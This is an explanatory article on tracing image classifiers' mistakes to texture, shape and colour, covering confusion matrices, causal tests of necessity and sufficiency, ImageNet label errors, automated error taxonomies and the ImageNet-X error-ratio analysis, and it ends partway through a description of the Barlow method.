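# Attributing image classifiers' mistakes to texture, shape and colour

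## What it means to attribute a mistake to a visual feature

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes. People usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of test pictures for which its answer matches the label. Accuracy measures how often the classifier is wrong but doesn't explain why. Error attribution is the attempt to trace mistakes to features of the picture, mainly an object's texture, shape or colour. Most of the research concerns convolutional networks (CNNs), neural networks that apply the same small learned filters at every position in an image.

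VGG-16, an older CNN of sixteen layers, classifies a photograph of a brambling as a junco. A brambling is a finch with an orange breast, and a junco is a mostly grey American sparrow. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) used an image generator to redraw the photograph until the network classified it as a brambling. The redrawn bird has an orange chest, a slightly different feather pattern, and a head and beak less like a junco's. So the mistake has at least three possible explanations. The original bird may have shown too little orange (colour), its plumage may have had the wrong fine pattern (texture), or its head and beak may have looked too much like a junco's (shape). Because the redrawing changed all three together, any one change might have been enough to correct the classification, or it might have taken two.

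A classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on colour, texture or shape. Three networks could each rely on a different one and still get the same number of photographs wrong. Something close to this happens with real models. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) built pairs of pictures from the same sixteen square patches, arranged to look like, say, a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other. A model scores on a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and guessing succeeds less than 2% of the time. Two models with nearly equal accuracy on ordinary photographs, 76.35% and 74.96%, scored 23.61% and 77.78% respectively on the pairs.

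### From class scores to a confusion matrix

A CNN receives an image as a grid of numbers. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, describe the usual design: early layers operate on very small regions, later layers combine information over larger ones, and the last step outputs one probability per class. That last step is normally a function called softmax. If the network gives class $c$ a raw score $z_c$, the probability is

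$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

and the prediction is the class with the largest probability. For one photograph of a cat, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, report 71.1% for tabby cat, 17.3% for grey fox and 3.3% for Siamese cat. The network was ResNet-50, a fifty-layer CNN that researchers in this field use more than any other as a test subject.

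Which of two classes ranks higher depends only on the difference between their raw scores. The classifier could therefore have mistaken the brambling for a junco because the photograph lacked something that raises the brambling score or because it contained something that raises the junco score, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which.

ResNet-50 and most related models are trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 photographs for validation. Some classes are broad, but many are a single species of bird or breed of dog, and these are often hard to tell apart.

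A confusion matrix is a table of those calls. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell counts images. Here is an invented one for three birds, with 100 photographs of each:

| True class | Predicted brambling | Predicted junco | Predicted goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Junco | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Goldfinch | 4 | 1 | 95 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, 270 of 300, which gives an accuracy of 90%. The brambling row shows that the classifier got 20 bramblings wrong and labelled 17 of them juncos. Those 17 make up more than half of all 30 mistakes. The junco column shows how far to trust the answer "junco", since 17 of the 113 images given that label, about 15%, were really bramblings. The reverse mistake was less common, with only 4 juncos labelled as bramblings. A classifier with five images in every off-diagonal cell would have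 the same accuracy, but its mistakes would be spread evenly across the pairs of classes.

For all of ImageNet, the confusion matrix has a million cells. Each row covers only 50 validation images, and there are 999 possible wrong answers, so most cells are empty and even a real confusion pair (a true class and the wrong class predicted for it) may come from only a few photographs. The matrix also records only which classes get mixed up. Bramblings and juncos differ in colour, but also in pattern and in the head, so we can't tell from the matrix which difference the network missed.

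### Shape, texture and colour

Global shape is the overall outline of an object and the arrangement of its parts. Local shape is the contour and structure of one part, visible in a small region of the image. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an iPod and a comic book. Both are rectangles, so they share a global shape, but they differ in the structures inside the rectangle.

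Local and global shape can also lead to different mistakes. When Baker and colleagues gave a network a simplified black silhouette of a bear, drawn mostly with straight segments, its top answers included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch", but no other four-legged animal. A bear and a warplane differ in overall shape, but the two silhouettes share straight edges joined by short curves. The researchers took the answers as a sign that the network was using local shape without global shape, and went on to test this idea.

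Texture is a fine, repeating surface pattern, such as fur or honeycomb. Colour means hue and saturation, separate from brightness and layout. It is the easiest feature to remove, because converting a photograph to greyscale preserves the contours and most of the surface detail.

The difficult distinction is between texture and local shape. Geirhos and colleagues call a region a texture if its statistics are the same everywhere in it. By that definition one bottle is an object and a wall of bottles is a texture, even though each bottle in the wall has a shape. Kim and colleagues require that a texture repeat within patches of various sizes, and they count distinctive structure that does not repeat as shape. Doshi and colleagues count anything inside one of their sixteen patches as local texture, which can include an eye or an ear because each patch is a quarter as wide as the picture. Burgert,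 Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also cut images into squares and shuffle them. They treat a three-by-three shuffle as a loss of global shape and a six-by-six shuffle as a loss of local shape, so by their definition an intact eye is local shape.

Part of the trouble comes from how researchers model texture in the first place. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, represent a texture by the correlations between a network's filters. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the entry for filters $i$ and $j$ is

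$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik} F_{jk}$$

The sum runs over all positions, so it discards where features are and keeps which features occur together. In early layers these features are edges and spots. In later layers they can be parts of objects, and Gatys and colleagues found that the representation makes object information more explicit from layer to layer. A "texture" in this sense can therefore include object parts such as beaks, but not their locations.

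CNNs may not distinguish shape from texture at all. Baker and colleagues argue that a network has no obvious way to separate figure from background, in which case it would treat an animal's outline and a stripe on its coat alike, as edges. So when two papers disagree about whether a model uses texture, it helps to check first whether they would both count the same stripe as texture. For example, the pale bar on a brambling's wing is local texture if everything inside a patch counts as texture, but local shape if texture has to repeat.

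### Association, preference and dependence

"The network got it wrong because of the colour" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest reading is an association, meaning that the feature is more common among misclassified images than among correctly classified ones. Suppose that 15 of the 20 misclassified bramblings in the table have a dull chest, but only 5 of the 80 correctly classified ones do. The network then fails on 15 of 20 dull birds (75%) and 5 of 80 bright ones (about 6%), which is a strong association. The first count alone wouldn't establish this, so the feature has to be labelled on both correct and incorrect images, preferably by people who don't know which are which. *ImageNet-X* (2022) supplies labels of this kind for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Trained annotators compared each image with three typical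 images of its class and marked which of sixteen factors, such as pose or occlusion, set it apart.

An association between a feature and a mistake can't rule out that the mistake was caused by another feature that tends to occur with the first. A dull-chested brambling may be a female or a bird in winter plumage, in which case its head and back look different too. Baker and colleagues make the same point about texture and shape, which occur together so often in natural photographs that a network's accuracy on them is weak evidence of which one it uses.

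To show that a classifier prefers one feature to another, we need images in which the two indicate different classes. Geirhos and colleagues made such an image by giving a cat the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 assigned 63.9% probability to Indian elephant. The network must also be able to recognise the object and the texture separately. Otherwise, its failure to answer "cat" might only mean that it couldn't make out the cat. Geirhos and colleagues therefore started from object and texture images that all four of their networks had classified correctly. They concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet prefer texture.

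A classifier's preference for one feature over another matters only when the features point to different classes, and in most photographs they don't. In an ordinary photograph of a brambling, for example, the colour, plumage and beak all point to the same class. Attributing a particular mistake to a preference therefore requires showing that the features in that photograph conflicted. A preference for texture also doesn't mean that the network has no usable information about shape. The network may contain information about shape that is outweighed by other information, which Baker and colleagues call the latency problem.

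A classifier depends on a feature if changing that feature changes its prediction. To test this, researchers edit only that feature, run the classifier again and compare the predictions. Burgert and colleagues, who used this method to argue that CNNs depend most on local shape, point out that the features a model depends on can differ from those it prefers when features conflict. A model may follow a feature in a conflict because the feature is conspicuous there, and it may depend heavily in natural images on another feature that it would not follow in a conflict.

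It is hard to edit one feature and leave everything else alone. Burgert and colleagues concede that their edits weaken a feature without eliminating it and can introduce artefacts, such as the block edges that come from shuffling squares of an image. A fair test therefore needs a comparison edit that does similar damage without touching the feature. A fall in accuracy after an edit shows how much the classifier's correct answers relied on the edited feature, so explaining its mistakes requires running the edit on the images it misclassified.

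### Features that cause an error and features that keep it in place

An intervention can test whether a feature is sufficient or necessary for an error in a particular image. The feature is sufficient if adding it makes a correct prediction wrong, and necessary if removing it makes a wrong prediction correct.

Baker and colleagues give an example of sufficiency, though with silhouettes rather than photographs. A network classified a black silhouette of a cannon correctly but misclassified the same silhouette in red, with "fire engine" among its five most probable answers. The outline was the same in both images, so the change in colour caused the mistake.

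For a single image and a single edit, the two directions are the same experiment read forwards and backwards: painting the red cannon black again brings back the right answer. They separate once there are many images. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, define a probability of necessity and a probability of sufficiency for a classifier's output, with classifiers of faces as their example. With "error" as the output, $F$ for the feature (1 if present) and $E$ for the error (1 if the image is misclassified), their definitions become

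$$\text{necessity} = P(E_{F \leftarrow 0} = 0 \mid F = 1,\ E = 1)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = P(E_{F \leftarrow 1} = 1 \mid F = 0,\ E = 0)$$

where the arrow means that someone has set the feature to that value by editing the image. Necessity looks only at images that have the feature and are wrong, and sufficiency only at images that lack it and are right.

In the invented brambling example, let the feature be a dull chest. The classifier gets 15 dull birds wrong. Suppose painting their chests orange corrects 6 of them, which makes the necessity 0.4. The classifier gets 75 bright birds right, and suppose dulling their chests makes it misclassify 15, which makes the sufficiency 0.2. Chest colour clearly affects the classifier, but if the 5 bright birds that were already misclassified stay wrong, the artificially dulled group has an error rate of 20 in 80, or 25%, against 75% for the birds that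 were dull to begin with. Most of that gap must come from whatever else accompanies a dull chest.

Low necessity can also result from redundancy. If the dull chest and the junco-like head would each produce the error alone, repairing only one leaves the prediction wrong, so a researcher who repairs them one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither contributed. The photograph that Motzkus and colleagues studied could be such a case, or a single change might have been enough. Colour, texture and shape can each be edited or left alone, which gives eight versions of the picture. The results are known for only two, the original and the one with all three changes. Testing the other six would show whether one feature was enough and whether any was indispensable, provided that someone could edit each feature without altering the others.

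"Sufficient" and "necessary" can also describe pixels instead of features. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) call a set of pixels sufficient if it is a minimal set that keeps the prediction when everything else is masked, and necessary if masking that set alone changes the prediction. A set that is both is a complete explanation. The definitions apply equally to wrong predictions, but a patch of pixels contains colour, texture and shape together, so finding the patch does not show which of them mattered.

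Whether something is sufficient for a prediction depends on what surrounds it, as Kelly and Chockler's ladybug example shows. ResNet-50 classified a photograph as "ladybug", and a small subset of its pixels was enough to get the same answer. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (they give the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another) changed the answer to a young newt, and restoring all the pixels changed it back to "ladybug". Similarly, a dull chest that changes the prediction against a grey sky might not change it against snow.

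Researchers first check the labels, because a mistake caused by a wrong label needs no visual explanation. They then group the remaining mistakes by visual factor and test the model on altered images to see which features it prefers and depends on in general. Next, they examine particular confusion pairs and single photographs. Finally, they try to fix the errors, which is when they are most likely to discover a wrong attribution.

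## Separating real mistakes from faulty labels

Some apparent mistakes that lower a classifier's top-1 accuracy (accuracy that counts only its most probable class) are faults in the labels. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes an ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge labelled "pier". Another, labelled "computer mouse", also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, but a classifier gets no credit for naming any of those. Some classes also mean the same thing, such as "notebook computer" and "laptop". It is pointless to ask whether texture or colour made a network answer "laptop" for a notebook computer, so researchers remove such cases first. Leaving them in could also create a false pattern, because *ImageNet-X* found that label errors are concentrated in the same visual factors as model errors.

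### How many labels are wrong

Volkov and colleagues had a team of seven relabel all 50,000 validation photographs from scratch, drawing boxes around the objects that a viewer notices at once. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that contained no ImageNet class. They also found more than one class in 33.3% of the photographs, whereas earlier relabelling projects had found several in only 11% to 21.6%. The new figure is higher partly because the annotators began by labelling everything they could find, including objects a few dozen pixels across, before settling on a looser rule.

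The species labels are probably the least reliable, because the annotators were not wildlife experts. They identified one snake labelled "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder only after a reverse image search led them to a biologist in Utah. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the project, which covered 625 classes and left out most of the difficult wildlife. Annotators reviewed difficult photographs for which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had given a different answer from theirs, and they adopted or added its answer in about half the cases. The team is now rechecking the full set with suggestions from models of this kind.

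The overall error rate is better established than whether any particular label is wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compares the new labels with ReaL, a 2020 relabelling in which people accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. For 86% of photographs, the two sets agree on whether the original label is right. But of the 9,858 original labels that are wrong according to at least one set, only 3,008 are wrong according to both.

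Wrong labels are more common among a classifier's errors than in the dataset as a whole. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong labels among all images, $f$ the share of images that the classifier gets "wrong", and $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that it gets "wrong". The share of wrong labels among its errors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

Guo found that a ResNet-50 disagrees with the label on about a quarter of the photographs, and that 28% of these have a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all the photographs. These figures imply that the network disagrees with the label on about 63% of wrongly labelled photographs but only about 20% of correctly labelled ones.

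Faulty labels are a bigger problem when a researcher studies only the hardest images. Guo ran 66 classifiers and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Among those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object for which no classifier named a class that was present. Having people select the images can help. In ImageNet-Hard, a test set of images that a classifier failed on at every zoom setting, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label. The figure is about 10%, by one annotator's count, for ImageNet-A, where people picked out clear pictures of single objects from the images that classifiers had failed on.

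Bad labels also hide mistakes. Kisel and colleagues scored EVA-02, a transformer (a network that relates patches of an image to one another instead of sliding small filters over it), on 31,250 photographs with both the old and the new labels. Its accuracy was almost the same, 90.13% with the old labels and 90.04% with the new, but it was right under both on only 84.37% of the photographs. So nearly 6% of its answers, about 1,800, went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. The annotators had rejected the original label and found other classes in 2,972 photographs, and EVA-02 repeated the rejected label in about 60% of them. Unless the annotators were wrong, those 1,800 answers are real mistakes that nobody would find by checking only the answers that counted as wrong under the old labels.

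One likely reason is that the training photographs have similar faults, which a network can learn. Researchers have mostly relabelled the validation set, but *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature* (Chen, Harun and Kanan, 2026) uses automated annotation to give training photographs several labels each.

### Reviewing every mistake by hand

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) examined the mistakes that remain after correcting labels. They tested ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion parameters, on about 20,000 validation photographs for which earlier experts had listed several acceptable classes. Its multi-label accuracy, the share of predictions that were on the photograph's list, was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes.

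Five reviewers went through the 676 apparent mistakes. For 221 of them, no earlier expert had judged that prediction for that photograph, so all five reviewers judged it separately, discussed any disagreement and took a majority vote. In one case, they accepted "taxi" for an ordinary-looking yellow car after recognising a bridge in the background, identifying the city and looking up what its taxis look like. After a second round that covered all the apparent mistakes, 378 still counted as mistakes. The other 298, or 44%, were correct or unclear, or had a faulty label.

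That 44% is in addition to the apparent errors that the earlier multi-label cleaning had already removed. ViT-3B has a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%, so it should disagree with the original labels on roughly 2,100 of 20,000 photographs. If so, fewer than a fifth of those disagreements were real errors.

The reviewers sorted the 378 into four categories:

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: the true and predicted classes are similar | 64.0% | Wall clock called a sundial |
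| Fine-grained, out of vocabulary: the model names a class similar to an object that has no ImageNet class | 14.3% | Chinchilla called a hamster, in a picture with the label "syringe" |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an object that isn't there, or the prediction has little in common with the true class | 13.8% | Desk, mouse and monitor called a desktop computer |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class resembles another class | 7.9% | Stove called a hamper |

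They also graded the severity of each mistake. A major mistake, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle, would be obvious to someone who knows the class definitions. A minor mistake is subtler, such as confusing the kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees, two breeds of large white dog. About 41% of the mistakes were major. The proportions were similar for a second model, Greedy Soups, which had 249 mistakes left after review. Vasudevan and colleagues admit that some mistakes fit none of the categories well and others could fit more than one.

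Most of the confused class pairs turned up only once or twice, so fixing a few pairs would not remove many of the errors.

Vasudevan and colleagues built ImageNet-M, a test set of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong models made a major mistake. The set contains 36 fine-grained errors, 15 spurious correlations, 12 out-of-vocabulary errors and 5 non-prototypical examples. The best model they tried, excluding those used to select the photographs, got 42 right. They recommend looking at the individual mistakes as well as the score, because 68 images are too few to rank models reliably.

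### Sorting mistakes automatically

Expert review takes too long to repeat for hundreds of models. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorts errors using the four categories. It runs six checks in order of increasing severity and puts each error in the first category that fits.

1. Overlapping classes. The program accepts a prediction that means the same as the label or includes it. "Tusker", meaning any animal with tusks, is acceptable for an African elephant. The reverse is not, because a tusker could be a boar.
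2. Several correct labels. It accepts any class that human annotators have listed for the photograph, such as "barn" for an ox standing near a barn. Everything that fails both checks is a multi-label error.
3. Fine-grained errors. Peychev and colleagues grouped similar classes by hand into 161 superclasses, based on what an untrained person might confuse. If the true and predicted classes share a superclass, as French horn and cornet do, the error is fine-grained.
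4. Out-of-vocabulary errors. The program finds the ten most similar training photographs using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If any of them belongs to the superclass of the prediction, something like the predicted class is probably in the picture. CLIP then scores a list of possible names, some of them outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If an outside name scores highest, the error is out of vocabulary. This is how the program handles a picture of butterflyfish with the label "coral reef" that a model calls "rock beauty", another reef fish.
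5. Non-prototypical examples. The program looks the photograph up in the list of 36 that Vasudevan and colleagues had marked as unusual.
6. Spurious correlations. It checks whether the predicted class often appears together with a class that is in the picture. One model answered "ski" for a person in a ski mask in the Alps, with no skis in view. The program uses 1,019 such pairs, which Peychev and colleagues extracted from the ReaL labels.

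Anything left over counts as an unexplained model failure.

The program left 62 of the 378 ViT-3B mistakes unexplained and agreed with the experts on 73.1% of the other 316. For Greedy Soups, the agreement was 74.1%. These figures are less impressive than they look because most of the errors are fine-grained, and a rule that called every error fine-grained would have agreed with the experts on 68.7% for ViT-3B and 73.2% for Greedy Soups. Of the 52 errors that the experts attributed to spurious correlations, the program put only 7 in that category and left 23 unexplained. Agreement on the non-prototypical category isn't independent, because the list for that category came from the same experts.

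The experts' own sorting was subjective, so a disagreement with them isn't necessarily the program's mistake. Peychev and colleagues re-examined the 85 disagreements for ViT-3B and judged the experts clearly better in only 32, though they were assessing their own program. The program seems good enough for identifying fine-grained errors and broad trends, but not for deciding that a particular mistake came from a spurious correlation.

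### Accuracy predicts the mix of errors

Peychev and colleagues ran the program on 962 models, including CNNs and transformers of many sizes. They report that top-1 accuracy strongly predicts the share of all error types. The one exception in their detailed results is non-prototypical errors, which did not correlate strongly with multi-label accuracy, though 36 photographs are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

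As accuracy rises, the share of unexplained failures falls, so better models make fewer and less serious mistakes. For manufactured objects, this share falls about three times as steeply above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy as below it. Fine-grained confusions account for up to 88% of multi-label errors on living things and up to 50% on manufactured objects, where spurious correlations reach about 15% for the best models. At equal accuracy, models trained on more images made fewer severe errors.

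Two models with similar accuracy will usually have similar profiles under this taxonomy, even if they differ in their use of global shape as much as the two models that Doshi and colleagues compared. None of the six checks tests how a model responds to shape.

### From error categories to visual features

The categories describe how the predicted class relates to the true class, or to whatever else is in the picture, but don't identify a visual cause. The fine-grained check uses only the two class names, not the photograph, so every French horn that a model classifies as a cornet gets the same category, whether the model used the colour of the brass, the local shape of the valves or the outline of the whole instrument. A spurious correlation is just as ambiguous, since "ski" could come from the whiteness of the snow, its texture or the shape of the goggles. "Non-prototypical" is the closest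 to a visual description, but it doesn't record what is unusual about the object.

Texture comes up once in the results, where Peychev and colleagues noticed slightly different trends for transformers and modern CNNs and suggested that the CNNs might rely more on texture. They present this as speculation, and they couldn't test it with their categories.

What the categories can do is narrow down which mistakes to examine. Suppose a model disagrees with the original label on 1,000 photographs (all the numbers here are invented):

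| Reason for removal | Removed | Left |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction means the same as the label, or includes it | 50 | 950 |
| Prediction names another object in the picture | 350 | 600 |
| Label is wrong and prediction is right | 100 | 500 |
| Picture contains no ImageNet class | 60 | 440 |
| Reviewers can't decide | 40 | 400 |

The 400 that remain are real mistakes. The original label was also wrong for 30 of them, so these need a new true class, which moves them to a different row of the confusion matrix. Suppose the 400 divide into 240 fine-grained errors, 50 out-of-vocabulary errors, 20 non-prototypical examples, 40 spurious correlations and 50 unexplained failures.

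Comparing the true class with the predicted one makes little sense for the out-of-vocabulary errors. If a model calls a chinchilla a hamster and the label is "syringe", the difference in texture between syringes and hamsters doesn't explain the mistake. The spurious correlations need tests of the background instead, but someone should look at them first because the program identifies them poorly. That leaves 310 mistakes for which it is reasonable to ask whether the object's texture, shape or colour misled the model.

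Cleaning the errors can also change which confusions look important. If 25 of the 50 overlap cases were notebook computers that the model called laptops, that might have been the most common confusion in the original matrix, and a researcher could have spent weeks looking for the visual difference between the two classes.

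## Grouping mistakes by visual factor

The *ImageNet-X* labels record how each validation photograph differs from three typical images of its class, called prototypes. Researchers at Meta AI gave annotators a form with sixteen factors: pose, partial view, blocking by an object, blocking by a person, multiple objects, smaller, larger, brighter, darker, background, colour, shape, texture, pattern, style and subcategory (a distinct type or breed within the class). Annotators ticked every factor that applied, then described the difference in a sentence and again in a word or two. For one photograph of a cow, the annotator ticked six factors, including pose, background and colour, wrote "cow in water at the beach", and gave the main difference as "beach, far-away".

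This form lists texture and pattern as separate factors. The team gives a sheared sheep as its example of an unusual texture and a striped object as its example of an unusual pattern. If texture means any fine, repeating surface pattern, many of the "pattern" photographs are also unusual in texture.

Two photographs rarely share a background or a pose, so annotators ticked pose for about 80% of the images and background for about 70%. To find the main difference, the team used a language model to compare the annotator's written description with the names of the ticked factors, and kept the factor closest in meaning. This is the photograph's top factor. The counts for some of the factors are:

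| Factor | Photographs with the factor ticked | Photographs with it as top factor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Subcategory | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture | 878 | 283 |
| Blocking by an object | 219 | 80 |

The team's results for texture are therefore based on 283 of 50,000 photographs. Annotators noticed an unusual texture in another 595, but those count towards other factors because of how the annotators happened to word their descriptions.

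### The error ratio

For each factor, the team divided the error rate on photographs with that top factor by the overall error rate:

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{factor})}{P(\text{error})}$$

A ratio of 2 means that the model fails twice as often on those photographs as it does on average. The team also gives a second form, which compares how common the factor is among the errors with how common it is overall. The two are equal by Bayes' rule, which states that

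$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{factor}) = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error})\,P(\text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

Dividing both sides by $P(\text{error})$ gives

$$\frac{P(\text{error} \mid \text{factor})}{P(\text{error})} = \frac{P(\text{factor} \mid \text{error})}{P(\text{factor})}$$

The team's worked example is a vision transformer (ViT) with an accuracy of 84%. Its ratios for texture, occlusion and subcategory were between 2.02 and 2.11. Since it misclassifies 16% of all photographs, it misclassifies about a third of the photographs with each factor, such as an unusual texture (16% × 2.02 is 32%, and 16% × 2.11 is 34%).

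A high ratio doesn't mean that the factor accounts for many errors. Suppose a classifier gets 2,000 of 10,000 photographs wrong (the numbers are invented):

| Top factor | Photographs | Errors | Error rate | Error ratio | Share of all errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Texture | 100 | 50 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5% |
| Colour | 1,200 | 216 | 18% | 0.9 | 10.8% |
| Pose | 3,000 | 480 | 16% | 0.8 | 24.0% |
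| Everything else | 5,700 | 1,254 | 22% | 1.1 | 62.7% |

Texture has by far the highest ratio, but lowering its error rate to the average of 20% would fix only 30 of the 2,000 errors. Pose has the lowest ratio but nearly ten times as many errors as texture.

The real figures are similarly lopsided. The ViT fails on about 95 of the 283 texture photographs, and those failures make up a little over 1% of its roughly 8,000 errors. Even if it failed on the 15,031 pose photographs at only half its average rate, they would contribute about 1,200 errors.

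Small counts also make some of the ratios imprecise. For an error rate of one third on 283 photographs, the usual 95% margin is about 5 or 6 percentage points either way, so the ViT's ratio for texture could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 2.4. For the 80 photographs in which an object blocks the view, the margin is about 10 points. The team also splits the results by 17 broad groups of classes and reports, for example, that unusual texture is a particular problem for the ViT on household goods and clothing. The 283 texture photographs average only about 17 per group, so these finer results are best treated as tentative.

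### Similar weaknesses across 2,200 models

The team studied about 2,200 models. For 209 of them, mostly CNNs, it plotted accuracy on each factor against overall accuracy and found that overall accuracy predicts accuracy on each factor well. Most models struggled with differences in subcategory, texture and shape, and with images where an object blocked the subject or there were multiple objects. They did comparatively well when an image was unusual in colour, pattern, pose, background or brightness.

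Despite their different architectures, ResNet-50 and the ViT were weak on largely the same factors. The ratio for texture was about 2.5 for ResNet-50 and 2.1 for the ViT. Models trained on more images did better across the factors, but training methods designed to make models more robust brought no significant improvement. Self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels before they learn the classes, had slightly lower ratios for colour and texture.

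The ratios did shift when the team trained ResNet-50 with different strengths of three kinds of data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. Colour jitter, which randomly changes colour and brightness, lowered the ratios for colour and dark images but raised the ratio for pose. Gaussian blur also raised the ratio for pose but lowered the ratio for texture, perhaps because blurring removes fine detail and forces the network to use other cues. Random cropping lowered the ratios for pose and partial views but raised the ratio for subcategory.

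The team describes these as side effects on unrelated factors, but at least part of the effect could come from how the ratios are calculated. When every photograph has one top factor, the error ratios must average to 1, weighted by how common each factor is, so if one ratio falls, another has to rise. In the invented table, suppose colour jitter corrects half of the 216 colour errors and changes nothing else. The overall error rate drops from 20% to 18.9%, and the ratio for pose rises from 0.80 to 0.85, although the classifier gets the same pose photographs wrong. To show that colour jitter makes the classifier worse on pose photographs, researchers would need to compare the error rates on those photographs with and without it.

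Colour jitter is also a poor test of colour alone. The team's version changes brightness and contrast, converts some images to greyscale and inverts the bright tones in others, so the images have unusual lighting as well as unusual hues.

### From a texture tag to a texture bias

The team took ResNet-50's high ratio for texture as confirmation of Geirhos and colleagues' claim that CNNs are biased towards texture, and extended the claim to transformers. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) used the same labels to compare ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, with a ViT. They tested two versions of each, one trained on ImageNet labels and one trained with CLIP's method of matching images to captions. Texture had the highest error ratio for all four models, which they also took as a sign that current models are biased towards texture.

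A texture tag means that the object's texture is unusual, not that the model used texture to classify it. A network that recognises sheep by their fleece may well fail on a photograph of a sheared one. But shearing also makes the sheep's outline thinner, so a network that recognises sheep by their outline could fail on the same photograph. A network that gives texture and shape equal weight could also fail, because it has lost half of its evidence.

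The same reasoning would also imply that most models have a shape bias, since shape is among their worst factors too, but nobody draws that conclusion. If models struggle with both unusual textures and unusual shapes, the simplest explanation is that they use both texture and shape, or that photographs with either tag are hard for some other reason.

Vishniakov and colleagues' own results also suggest that the error ratio for texture doesn't measure a model's preference for texture over shape. When they tested the models on images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, the ViTs chose the shape more often than the ConvNeXts did. If the error ratio measured the same preference, the ViTs should have had clearly lower ratios, but the two architectures had similar ratios under each kind of training.

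The CLIP models chose shape more often than the ImageNet-trained ones and had lower ratios for texture, which fits the texture-bias reading. However, they were far less accurate overall, at about 67% compared with 85.5%, and Vishniakov and colleagues warn that the ratio is relative to overall accuracy. A model with a lower ratio can therefore get more of the texture photographs wrong. For example, a CLIP model with a ratio of 1.6 would get 53% of them wrong, whereas an ImageNet-trained model with a ratio of 2.2 would get 32% wrong.

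Colour's low ratio is equally weak evidence that networks ignore colour. An annotator who sees a red car beside three blue prototypes will tick "colour", even though the training set is full of red cars. The tag records a difference from the three prototypes, and in many classes such differences in colour are common. Annotators ticked texture much less often, possibly only when the difference was striking. Comparing the two ratios may therefore mean comparing mild differences in colour with severe differences in texture.

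Some classes also get certain tags more than others. Dogs, for instance, have fewer colour, pattern and shape tags than other classes, and many dog breeds are hard to tell apart. If a tag is common in difficult classes, its ratio will be high even if the factor itself does no harm. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which deals with medical images, uses a definition that avoids this. It requires the error rate to be much higher on images of a class with the attribute than on images of the same class without it:

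$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so few classes would have enough texture tags for this comparison. However, researchers could pool the differences across classes.

Another weakness of the labels is that each annotation comes from one person, though several people reviewed a subset of the photographs as a quality check. Annotators also had to use their judgement to tell texture from pattern.

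The prototypes are a more serious concern, because they are the correctly classified images to which ResNet-50 gave the highest probabilities. If ResNet-50 relies on texture, these images will have the clearest textures, and an "unusual" texture will partly mean one that lowers ResNet-50's confidence. The team points out that 115 more accurate models averaged 99.4% on the prototypes. Other models therefore classify these images accurately too, but they may share ResNet-50's biases. Prototypes chosen by people would be a better check.

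The third weakness is that the mistakes grouped by factor overlap with faulty labels. When the team scored the original labels against ReaL, the labels were about as accurate on each factor as the best models, so faulty labels may explain some of the apparent trouble with texture.

### Finding factors automatically

A fixed list can only find the factors that someone thought to put on it. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, describe a method called Barlow that takes its factors from a neural network. It works as follows:

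1. A second network, separate from the one under study, converts each image into a long list of feature values. This second network is a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. Networks trained this way tend to have features that people can recognise when a program exaggerates them in an image.
2. The researcher picks a class and gathers either all images with that label or all images that the model assigns to it.
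3. Barlow selects the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the model was right or wrong.
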